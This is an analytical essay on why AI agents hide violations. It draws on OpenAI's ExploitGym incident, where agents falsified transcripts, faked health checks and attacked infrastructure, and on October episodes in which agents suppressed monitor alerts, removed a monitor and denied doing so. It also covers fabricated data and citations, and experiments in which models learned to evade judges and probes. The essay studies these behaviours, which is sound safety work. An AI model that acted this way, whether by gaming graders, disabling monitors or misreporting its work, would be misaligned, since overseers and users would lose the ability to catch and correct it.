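OpenAI's statement could also be true of this incident only because nothing was reading the transcripts. The ExploitGym grader checked only the flag, and OpenAI says its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. In that case, the statement is not evidence of what would have happened if a grader had been reading the transcripts.

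The two accounts are therefore compatible only if OpenAI's sentence means something narrower than it first appears to. OpenAI could settle the matter by comparing the falsified steps in the 96 transcripts with whatever record its graders and monitors would have received for those steps. Until then, METR's finding is more informative for anyone designing a trajectory grader, because it identifies specific false outputs in records that an investigator read, while OpenAI does not say which logs its broader assurance covers.

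### Whom the agents were trying to fool

Both organisations found that the agents focused much more on automated checks than on people. In the cases METR examined, whenever agents gave a reason to manipulate a transcript, it was to fool the scorer. Searches for attempts to deceive humans found only rare and fairly weak examples. The clearest ones targeted Hugging Face, where one agent submitted malicious code with a description that made it sound like routine diagnostics.

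The agents also did not appear to disguise their reasoning. They wrote openly about producing a clean, fake trajectory for the scorer, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those plans. METR separately searched for agents that reasoned about manipulating their chain of thought and found none. This evidence fits OpenAI's view better than the view that the agents generally wanted to avoid discovery, because an agent hiding from human investigators would have good reason to keep its plans out of the text.

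METR isn't sure why the agents overlooked their reasoning. It points out that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The agents may have known this, or may have learned in training that scorers don't penalise what they write there. They may also have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge of how scorers work. The evidence about motives comes mostly from what agents wrote, so it would miss an agent that wanted to deceive people but didn't say so.

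Agents also tried to evade automated checks other than the scorer. METR reports that they frequently reasoned about how to get past security systems at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, including by faking the health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure ran. In most of the examples METR saw, the agent was short-sighted and dealt with whatever check was blocking its next step. Evading these checks does not directly earn a score. OpenAI's explanation can cover this behaviour if agents try to get around any automated obstacle between them and a pass, but that is broader than hiding from a grader.

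Some agents also took risks that could not have improved their own scores. Several agreed to end their runs early so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One had a very large budget left, but thought it had little to lose because it believed it was already disqualified and reasoned that its own utility might be "already near zero". Reward hacking explains why agents targeted the scorer, but it does not by itself explain why they pursued a cheat that would benefit only others. OpenAI suggests that agents learned to work together in training, where they benefited from using an official collaboration tool, and carried the habit over to the message board.

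### Broken tasks and persistence

OpenAI's strongest evidence about the conditions behind the incident is that agents mostly discussed tasks for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% counts each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

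Whether a model has solved a task doesn't establish whether the task can be solved honestly. The 22% is below the benchmark developers' estimate that 30–40% of targets are impossible to exploit as intended. That estimate may be too high, but some past solutions by OpenAI's models could also have been cheats, because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag from any source.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more reasoning effort available, and that they rarely gave up. This makes it hard to separate the effect of having an impossible task from the effect of spending more time. An agent with an impossible task keeps looking after one with an easy task would have finished, so it has more chances to find the board. A fairer comparison would give agents equal time on solvable and impossible tasks, then count how many in each group tried to hide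 something. The 93% figure measures which tasks agents talked about, and many of those agents may never have tampered with a record.

The agents' reasoning does suggest that impossible tasks helped cause their behavior. The agent that started the board concluded that its task had no solution, then asked other agents for ideas. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its assignment but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it". These statements show how the agents justified their actions, but the agents might have justified them differently if the task had been merely difficult.

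Being given an impossible task was clearly not enough to make agents hide violations. If tasks were spread evenly among tens of thousands of agents, several thousand must have had one that no OpenAI model had solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, and even on METR's looser estimates, about half of those it studied showed no interest in tampering. Differences in their budgets may explain some of this. The agents that did tamper also had access to the benchmark's paper and to techniques that others had posted.

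OpenAI's own account of training suggests that at least one of the events behind the incident, an agent being given a task it cannot complete, is ordinary, although the company calls the incident an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". In May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents it couldn't open, and another needed a protein database it couldn't reach, though OpenAI had not meant either task to be impossible. While trying to solve them, the agents probed the same type of software repository that later hosted the message board, and the second left a note there asking other agents for the missing file. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every problem has its intended solution. A developer with the same difficulties should expect some agents to train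 on broken tasks. OpenAI now plans to reward agents that recognise such tasks and stop.

### Shortcuts that earned reward

After the incident, OpenAI searched past training runs for similar behaviour with improved monitors that read the agents' reasoning, actions and outputs. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy's code, submitted that code as its own work, and received a positive reward. In its reasoning, it briefly wondered whether this was a "grading integrity" problem and decided that it was fine.

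Another agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full control of the machine and changed the time directly. It too received a positive reward.

OpenAI reports that this type of out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Sharing data through unauthorised channels also became more common, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat. OpenAI concludes that reward reinforced these habits and says they may have contributed to the model's later behaviour.

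The two examples show training rewarding a violation. The upward trend is weaker evidence about the cause, because models also become more capable during training and may probe more because they are better at it. OpenAI had also tuned its monitors to find the behaviours it knew about from the incident, which could make them less sensitive to other kinds of misconduct.

More importantly, in these examples the agent was rewarded for cheating, not for hiding it. OpenAI doesn't describe the agent altering a record or disguising what it did in either case, and it had no reason to if only the final result mattered. The examples can explain why the July agents broke rules and explored their surroundings, but they don't explain where the agents got the idea of falsifying a transcript.

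### Learned from reward or worked out on the spot

An agent might hide a violation from a scorer out of habit, because training rewarded hiding. Or training might have rewarded passing by any means, and the agent worked out that it had to hide the violation once it learned how the scorer operates. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for explicit reasoning about a training or evaluation mechanism in order to maximise reward. In its account of the incident, OpenAI leans towards the second explanation, with rewarded shortcuts as a background factor.

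Much of what the agents did looks like reasoning from information they had just acquired. They cited the benchmark's paper, inferred a specific check from it, and designed their tampering to defeat that check. They also weighed risks. One agent had planned to interfere with the scoring process but removed its code just before submitting, after estimating that the interference would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%.

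A simple model with invented numbers shows how strongly such a calculation depends on beliefs about the scorer. Suppose an agent has an impossible task but already knows the flag. Let $b$ be the probability it assigns to the scorer reading its transcript, $s$ the chance that tampering would fool such a scorer, and $c$ the chance that tampering ruins the run. If a scorer that reads an untouched transcript always catches the cheating, the agent's chances of passing are:

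$$P(\text{submit openly}) = 1 - b, \qquad P(\text{tamper}) = (1 - c)(1 - b + bs).$$

If the agent is 90% sure that the scorer reads transcripts and gives tampering a 30% chance of working, an open submission passes only 10% of the time. Tampering improves the agent's chance of passing unless the risk of ruining the run is above about 73%. If the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the scorer reads transcripts, an open submission passes 90% of the time, and tampering improves on that only if the risk of ruining the run is below about 3%. An agent with no habit of hiding violations could therefore start working hard to hide them after one paper raises its estimate that the scorer reads transcripts, whether or not the new estimate is correct.

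This would also weaken the protection that a very low starting rate of hiding might give a developer, because an agent that can deduce what a grader will check may hide a violation the first time it encounters that grader. If this happens in training and the agent passes, the reward can then make hiding a habit. The ExploitGym runs could not have had this effect, because they were evaluations and their scores were not meant for training the model.

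Other evidence suggests that training contributed something more specific than general ability. The agents did not disguise their reasoning, even though they expected the scorer to read everything else. This is easier to explain as learned indifference than as careful deduction. Højmark and colleagues' comparison of early and late checkpoints suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more responsive to what they think graders want. Neither result shows that training rewarded hiding. Both would also fit a model that had learned to take graders into account and worked out how to hide violations when it needed to.

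The setting also had a large effect. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. That measurement covers attacks, not tampering with transcripts. It suggests that these violations depended on the situation, although a learned habit can also vary with context.

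A variant of the counterfactual test would give more direct evidence. A developer could give agents the same impossible tasks and tell one group that the scorer checks only the flag, a second that it also reads their actions, and a third that it reads their reasoning as well. If the agents work out what to do as they go, the first group should have no reason to tamper, and the third should start disguising its reasoning. Tampering in the first group would suggest habit, if the agents believed what they were told.

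A developer could test the role of reward by comparing checkpoints from a single training run. Each checkpoint would receive the same tasks and the same description of the scorer, so that later ones had no more information about what to hide from. If later checkpoints tampered more often, training would be responsible in some way, but the increase could reflect greater skill. To separate the effect of reward from that of skill, the developer could train a second copy on tasks that all have honest solutions and compare it with the original once both had reached similar ability. If the copy rarely hid anything, that would support OpenAI's emphasis on broken tasks.

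METR's investigation could not settle the question, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR also had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI could find more direct evidence in its past training runs. It could search them for attempts to hide a violation, compare the rewards those attempts earned with the rewards for similar violations that were not hidden, and check whether hiding became more common afterwards.

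## The view that agents also hide violations from the people they work for

The agents in the July 2026 incident mostly tried to fool automated checks and rarely people. But agents have also hidden violations, or done something close to it, during ordinary work for someone who wasn't scoring them. They would have no reason to do this if they hid violations only to pass a scorer. Most of these cases also have a less worrying explanation. The agent may have read an instruction too literally, copied code that lacked a safeguard, written a poor report, or carried over a habit from being scored in training.

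### Two agents that weakened their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened monitors, which raise alerts about misbehaviour but don't affect an agent's reward. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work inside the company and, as far as is known, were not being scored on it.

The first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. On October 3, a researcher asked it to turn employee feedback from a Slack channel into evaluation tasks and told it not to post anything in Slack. Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno disattivato il sistema di monitoraggio* reports that the monitor later stopped the agent from saving its results. The researcher told the agent to send the monitor's findings somewhere else, but saving would then also have sent a message.

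Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent first decided that the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent it had assigned to the repair agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received a warning. The main agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

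On October 6, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it weakened that instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents took the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent. Astra reported that the work was done without mentioning these changes. When the user asked about the monitor, Astra replied, "No I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*.

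The agent in the first case could plausibly have read the ban too literally. Alerts are in a sense messages, and SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that the conversation had run for another 82 messages before the agent applied the ban to alerts. But the agent had already read the ban correctly once, and its subagent had warned it. If it was still unsure, it could have asked the researcher, who had just helped it with the same monitor.

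Suppressing the alerts doesn't clearly count as concealment either. The agent treated it as part of obeying the researcher, and it is unclear whether the alerts would have revealed any violation. The agent's report is more troubling because it truthfully said that no messages had been sent but left out what the researcher most needed to know.

Copying explains much of the second case. The reference code had no monitor. That isn't unusual at OpenAI, since SMARTmania reports that evaluations of weaker models don't require one. An agent that copied the reference faithfully would drop the monitor and then have to deal with a test that no longer passed. But copying doesn't explain the denial, or why Astra weakened an explicit instruction when it delegated the job.

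The denial could be a mistake. Astra's answer refers to an "enabled" monitor, so it may have believed that the monitor wasn't active. But OpenAI calls the answer false, and Punto Informatico reports that Astra had confirmed to its subagent that the migration should go ahead without monitoring, which makes a mistake less likely. The denial is the strongest evidence in either episode that an agent misled a person about its violation, although it is one answer in one run.

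OpenAI has also seen several agents launch new deployments with monitoring switched off, although the agents themselves were still monitored. The repetition makes a one-off accident a less likely explanation for the October episodes, but a default setting or a copied template could produce the same pattern. It is not known whether those agents tried to hide the missing monitor.

OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have what OpenAI calls "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular". The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. If they do, an ambiguous instruction could be an excuse for the behaviour rather than its cause. Both episodes fit this possibility, since each agent considered keeping the monitoring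 intact before finding a reading of its instructions that allowed it not to.

### A forbidden calculation behind a correct answer

In a much smaller case, an agent broke a procedural rule but gave a normal-looking answer. A 2025 course from Google and the data-science site Kaggle included an example agent for converting currencies. It was instructed to look up the fee and the exchange rate with tools, pass the calculation to a second agent, and never do arithmetic itself. In the course's own example, the second agent sent back a completion message that contained no result. A researcher rebuilt the setup with a newer Google model, Gemini 3, to see how it would handle the missing result.

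In one run, the agent told the user that the fee was $12.50, which left $1,237.50 to convert, for a total of 103,430.25 rupees. The figures are correct, but none of them appears in any tool's output, so the agent must have calculated them itself. An end-state grader that checked the total would pass this answer, and a trajectory grader would have to notice that the second agent's reply contained no number to catch the violation.

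Gemini 3 produced a forbidden final figure in 16 of the first 20 runs in which the second agent failed to supply one. Rates for the other models tested ranged from 65% to 100%. When Gemini 3 broke the rule, its answer never warned the user that anything had gone wrong. Across all the models, only two of the 102 answers with a forbidden final figure included a warning. Some of Gemini 3's answers also credited the calculation to the second agent. Summaries of its reasoning show that it sometimes recognised that it was breaking the rule and could have reported the failure instead.

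Unclear instructions may explain why the agent broke the rule. Under those instructions, the agent had to stop if a tool's status was "error", but the second agent's reply had no such status. Another researcher repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which broke the rule in every run under the original instructions. It never broke the rule when instructed to stop and tell the user if any tool seemed not to work, even if that left the conversion unfinished. The new instructions also differed in other wording, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered.

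Confusion explains the false credit less well, because an agent that is unsure whether to stop can still know who did the arithmetic. The second experiment can't settle this, because once the agent stopped breaking the rule, it had nothing to hide. The evidence from reasoning is also weak, since it consists of selected excerpts from summaries and nobody has counted how often such passages occur.

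A habit learned from scoring would fit the case well. An agent trained only with graders that check the end state could learn to supply the missing number in the expected form without aiming to keep the user uninformed.

### Hidden mistakes and invented sources

GPT-5.6 Sol provides more direct evidence of whom agents hide violations from. When a task outgrows the text an agent can process at once, the agent writes itself a summary and continues from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that, during Sol's training, many instances added instructions to these summaries to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. Some of the instructions were to invent missing historical data without disclosing it, and to hide that source versions didn't match.

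Poor reporting can't easily explain this, because the agent wrote down its plan to mislead before it wrote the report. Reading instructions too literally doesn't explain it either, since the agent wrote the instructions itself. But this happened in training, where the final answer presumably went to a grader, so an agent that planned to hide a mistake from "the user" may have been doing what scored best. OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions, including one to disregard its normal constraints. Odd instructions in summaries may therefore have causes other than a wish to hide something.

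In another of OpenAI's cases, a model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It found an exposed access key online and used it without authorisation, but still failed to get the figures. It then made them up and attributed them to the requested source. The false attribution hid this failure and may also have hidden the unauthorised access by making the search look ordinary. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned always to deliver an answer.

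In a stranger case, the model used a short program to find the correct answer to a question about large lakes, but its instructions called for a citation from the web. It uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that. This is an almost pure case of over-literal reading, because the model satisfied the wording of the request while defeating its purpose. A user who glanced at the citation would still have been misled about where the answer came from.

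OpenAI warns that these reports describe individual instances and don't indicate how often misalignment occurs, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, says that the company's more recent audits found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. In these audits, other agents search for ways to make a model misbehave and adapt each attempt to the model's previous response, so the audits can establish that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

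In Anthropic's cases, earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview appear to have hidden violations from different audiences. The version that kept forbidden edits out of a change history may have been hiding them from people, since change histories are mainly for other developers. The version that deliberately made its estimate less accurate was more likely hiding the violation from whoever would grade it. Both inferences are uncertain, because a grader can also read a change history and a person can also grade an estimate.

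Many misleading reports hide something less serious than a broken rule. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the most common failures in deployed models as simple deception, such as pretending to have completed a task. OpenAI's system card for the newer GPT-6.2 models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. An agent that routinely omits obstacles will probably omit violations too, without treating them any differently.

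### How often it happens, and how well it works

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the broadest collection of such cases. In mid-2026 it contained 44 incidents in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own capability evaluations and 24 from public documents, including 13 from the Mythos Preview system card. Companies taking part in a METR assessment shared the other two anonymously.

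METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its assignment, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task's bounds, and the highest covers agents that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores incidents within each tier, so it helped score seven incidents from its own system card. For overreach, it considers how hard the same act would have been for a person, and for deception, how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably.

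Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. At least 7 of the 25 came from outside METR's evaluations, and METR believes that most of the public cases occurred in real use. This is reasonable evidence that deception also happens outside tests. The incidents don't show how often agents deceive users, though, because METR chose the most interesting examples from its own evaluations and companies chose what to publish.

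METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs. It concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it. The October episodes came later and weaken the finding about disabled monitors, since one agent cut off a monitor's alerts and another removed a monitor from a program. They don't contradict the finding about erased evidence. The step that would have prompted someone to look failed, but the first monitor kept recording its findings, and anyone who compared the old and new versions of the program could have seen what the second agent removed.

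Real coding sessions give a better idea of frequency. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the internal work of the research organisation Transluce. It defines monitor evasion as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, and overselling as making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives these rates for cases that its automated judges considered severe:

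| Source of sessions | Monitor evasion | Overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The SWE-chat rate corresponds to about 95 sessions with severe monitor evasion, while Transluce's rate rounds to zero and represents at most one session. This gap suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the models, the tasks or the way people give instructions. The definition also doesn't depend on motive, so it covers both an agent that switches off a slow review step to finish sooner and one that wants to avoid scrutiny.

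### When the wrongdoing belongs to someone else

Simulations in which agents suppress evidence of a company's fraud test something different from whether agents hide violations from their employers. The agent hides what its employer did, and the employer may want it hidden. Suppressing the evidence may then be obedience, even if it harms everyone outside the company.

Whether a model would destroy records to cover up fraud is relevant to how far anyone should trust it with records. But a model that did so could still be entirely honest with its employer about its own mistakes, and a model that refused could still leave its own rule violations out of every report. Evidence that a model does or doesn't cover up fraud therefore can't establish whether it hides its own violations, or vice versa.

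### Telling a tendency to hide from the other explanations

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to investigate motive with paired evaluations, by restarting agents repeatedly from the same point, and by examining the models' internal activations. A paired evaluation could compare a monitor with something equally inconvenient that has nothing to do with oversight, such as a program that emails progress updates. Half the runs could start from a record in which the agent has already broken a rule. Suppose that agents switched off the inconvenient program in the following numbers of runs out of 100 (the figures are invented):

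| What gets in the agent's way | Earlier violation | No earlier violation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 30 | 13 |
| Progress updates | 12 | 11 |

The bottom row measures how often agents remove any obstacle. Agents with no earlier violation remove the monitor only slightly more often than that, so we see little sign that they object to monitoring itself. An earlier violation raises the figure for the monitor by 17 and the figure for progress updates by 1. We would expect this difference of 16 if agents hide their own violations. If all four numbers were close to 12, excessive persistence alone could explain the behaviour.

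To help test whether the Sol agent read the ban on messages too literally, researchers could delete the ban and restart the agent from just before it changed its mind. If it then never suppressed alerts, the ban was necessary for the suppression, but the agent could still have been using it as an excuse. To help tell an excuse from an over-literal reading, researchers could replace the safety alerts with harmless notifications. An agent that simply reads too literally should silence both equally often. For the Astra case, researchers could supply reference code that lacks components other than the monitor. An agent that copies without thinking should drop those as readily as it dropped the monitor, and should admit it when asked.

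If an agent's reports are merely careless, they should omit facts that make it look good about as often as facts that make it look bad, and the agent should correct most of the omissions when asked directly. Nobody appears to have asked the currency agent whether it did the arithmetic itself. Its answer would show whether it is willing to lie about what it left out.

A habit of hiding violations that comes from training against a grader is harder to tell apart from a general tendency to hide them, because an agent may carry the habit over into its reports to users. The habit should be strongest on tasks that resemble the scored ones, and an otherwise identical agent trained without the grader shouldn't have it. An agent with a general tendency to hide violations should also do so on unfamiliar tasks, and should hide them most from whoever could act on them, whether or not they score the agent.

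These experiments need many runs because the behaviour is rare in ordinary work. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 1% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. They should need far fewer if they restart from a point where an agent has already gone wrong once. However, OpenAI notes that when it continues real sessions with simulated tools, inconsistent tool responses can reveal that the setting is artificial.

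Agents that recognise a test may also behave differently depending on what they think it measures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in a safety evaluation and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluation, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The evaluation tested whether agents respect warnings. Agents that guessed this succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded 22.8%.

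Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its correct purpose changed their success rates substantially, and telling them an incorrect purpose changed the rates substantially in the opposite direction. An agent in a test of monitor evasion might therefore remove the monitor because it thinks the test measures faithful copying of code, or leave it alone because it has guessed the real purpose. Researchers would have to track these guesses and compare the results with behaviour in real work. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched situations only approximately in their own comparison.

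OpenAI's December account of its alignment measurements gives no results from the planned tests of motive. According to the account, the Sol agent interpreted the ban on Slack messages as applying to monitoring notifications, which is also how the agent justified the decision.

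## Does penalising detected violations remove them or teach agents to hide them?

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The basic case for them is that leaving violations unpenalised also shapes behaviour, because training then rewards an unnoticed shortcut as much as honest work.

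Rewarding a safe exit should help most on tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly. In the earlier payoff example, complying on such a task earned nothing, so the grader had to catch 90% of hidden violations to remove the incentive to hide. If stopping and reporting the problem earned 0.5 points, the grader would need to catch only 40%. Training would also reinforce some honest behaviour. If three of the seven honest failures in the earlier group of eight had stopped and earned 0.5 each, they would have scored above the group average, though by less than the hidden violation did.

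However, the reward for stopping also creates an incentive to claim that solvable tasks are broken. An agent that completes a hard but solvable task 35% of the time would earn more by claiming it is broken if the grader accepted that claim more than 70% of the time. The grader therefore has to distinguish broken tasks from difficult ones, relying partly on the agent's own account. OpenAI's announcement gives no results.

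### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

OpenAI tries to keep the chain of thought away from graders during training. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising models for what they wrote in their reasoning could lead them to hide their plans rather than stop reward hacking. Monitors still read the reasoning, and since the incident OpenAI has required this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

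If graders never see an agent's reasoning, training cannot favour an attempt because its reasoning looks innocent. The pressure to look compliant then falls on actions and outputs. An agent could learn to disguise its actions while still stating its plan openly in its reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. But reasoning is often the clearest evidence of a violation, so graders that can't see it will probably catch fewer violations. Users also tend to judge an agent by its outputs, which training has pushed to look good.

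The separation can also fail. Graders accidentally received the chain of thought during some of the training for recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Even complete separation may not be enough, because the same model writes the reasoning and the output. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, cites evidence that grading outputs alone can also lead models to obscure their reasoning.

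A grader's verdicts are a poor guide to whether penalties work. Suppose agents break a rule in 40% of attempts early in training and the grader catches three-quarters of the violations, so it flags 30% of attempts. Later it flags 3%. The agents may be breaking the rule in 4% of attempts while the grader still catches three-quarters of the violations, or they may be breaking it as often as before while the grader catches 7.5% of them. A developer needs a separate count of violations to know which.

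### Most runs still learned to cheat

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer without a chain of thought in three environments where they could count cheating independently of the grader that set the penalty. The model found ways to cheat during training, without prompts that encouraged it to look for them.

| Environment | What earns reward | How the model can cheat |
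|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the tests with its own |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing only with a patient's wrong guess | Agree with the patient |
| Biography | Number of facts (counted double), share that are true, and writing quality | Invent facts |

The researchers ran each version of the training ten times, with the data in a different order each time. They tried two kinds of grader. One was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of cheating but no hint of the particular loophole. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For the coding environment, they had trained the probe on examples of deception from unrelated tasks. A flagged coding answer lost 3 points, the same number of points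 that a correct solution earned.

Without a grader, cheating answers came to outnumber correct ones in all ten coding runs. The same happened in most runs with either the judge or the probe. Models trained against the judge ended up solving slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe slightly fewer. A model trained without the loophole improved much more.

The judge also changed what cheating answers looked like. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of cheating answers from runs without a grader, but in 29% of those from runs with the judge. Printouts of labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. These features fit the definition of concealment used here because they do nothing to solve the problem and the judge missed cheats that had them slightly more often. The runs without a grader serve as the twin in the counterfactual test, since they show how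 often the features would have appeared anyway.

An even larger change was that the model mostly stopped admitting flaws in its code when it cheated. In runs without a grader, 42% of cheating answers said that the code was broken, inefficient or in need of work, compared with 6% in runs with the judge. The category is loose and includes some less candid remarks, but the judge caught answers containing these remarks more often than answers without them. Training against the judge therefore removed some of the evidence the judge had been using.

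The share of cheating answers with prose before the code rose from 20% to 37%, even though such prose made cheats easier for the judge to catch. The correlations are also tiny, about −0.03 for both the explanations and the printouts, and answers from the same run aren't independent. The results are good evidence that the judge changed how the model presented its cheating, but weak evidence that any one feature helped cheats get past the judge.

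A model can get past a probe in two ways. It can cheat in a form that the probe already misses, or its activations can shift until the probe no longer responds to the same text. To separate these, the researchers took the same answers and compared the probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's. The model first learned cheats that the probe already missed. Its activations shifted later, once cheating was common, mainly in and near the layer that the probe read. A lower score was enough to produce this shift, even though the model received no information about how the probe worked.

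In one run, the model's activations shifted even though cheating never took hold. The researchers had set the probe to flag answers readily, and at first it flagged about 60% of them, all wrongly. By the end of training it flagged almost none, but the share of known cheats it caught had also fallen, from 89% to 48%. A developer who looked only at the answers would have missed that the model had become much harder to monitor.

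### Why random errors are harder to exploit

Wong and colleagues also simulated imperfect graders by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated graders with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real graders that had been at least as accurate before training.

If a grader misses one cheat in ten at random, every style of cheating is equally likely to escape detection, so the model can't learn from the misses how to hide. But the cheats a real grader misses tend to have something in common, such as a reassuring explanation, and training reinforces whatever they share.

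The 90%-accurate grader also makes honesty pay better on average. A cheat in the coding environment earns 3.5 points and loses 3 if the grader catches it. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles, solves the problem about 35% of the time and loses 3 points in the 10% of cases where the grader wrongly flags it:

$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{trying: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

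The paper gives this comparison only for the 90%-accurate grader. Extending it to the others, with the error rates that the paper measured before training, helps to separate the effect of random errors from the effect of catching more cheats:

| Grader | Cheats caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
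| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Under the judge, cheating and honest attempts earned almost the same reward, so the judge should have discouraged cheating better than the 70%-accurate random grader did. In training it did no better, which supports the idea that the model exploited patterns in the judge's errors. The probe's failure is easier to explain, because cheating earned more reward than honest attempts from the start.

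### Changing the penalty, the judge and the problems

In the payoff example, catch rates stayed fixed, so a large enough penalty always made complying the best choice. In the coding experiments, larger penalties reduced cheating but also increased the pressure to evade the grader.

The researchers varied the size of the penalty, how readily the grader flagged answers, and whether the penalty grew with the grader's score. They then measured the ratio of the average penalty to the rest of the reward early in training. The higher this ratio, the fewer runs in which the model cheated (a correlation of −0.65), but the more its activations shifted away from the probe (a weaker correlation of 0.24). Small or rare penalties had no effect, because the model still gained more reward by cheating openly than it lost to the penalty.

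Very large penalties caused a different failure. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it grow with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers, such as one-line programs that made no attempt at the problem. The penalty had also applied to honest failures, and these empty answers avoided it. The paper counts this as evading the grader, though a developer who looked only at the number of detected cheats would have considered it a success.

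Another option is to drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This prevented the shift in activations when probes flagged the answers, though the model could still learn cheats that the probe missed, and it brought no benefit when judges flagged them. Even when perfect labels were used to drop every successful cheat, cheating still took over in four of ten runs. Training continued to reinforce answers that replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution, because the labels didn't count those as cheating. An agent could learn to edit tests in the same way if its grader flagged the edits only when the underlying work was wrong.

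The four judges the researchers compared had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 but hurt GLM 5.1, which seemed to become more vulnerable to comments that justified replacing the tests.

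Training against one judge also made cheating harder for other judges to catch. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. A judge kept out of training is therefore only a partly independent check.

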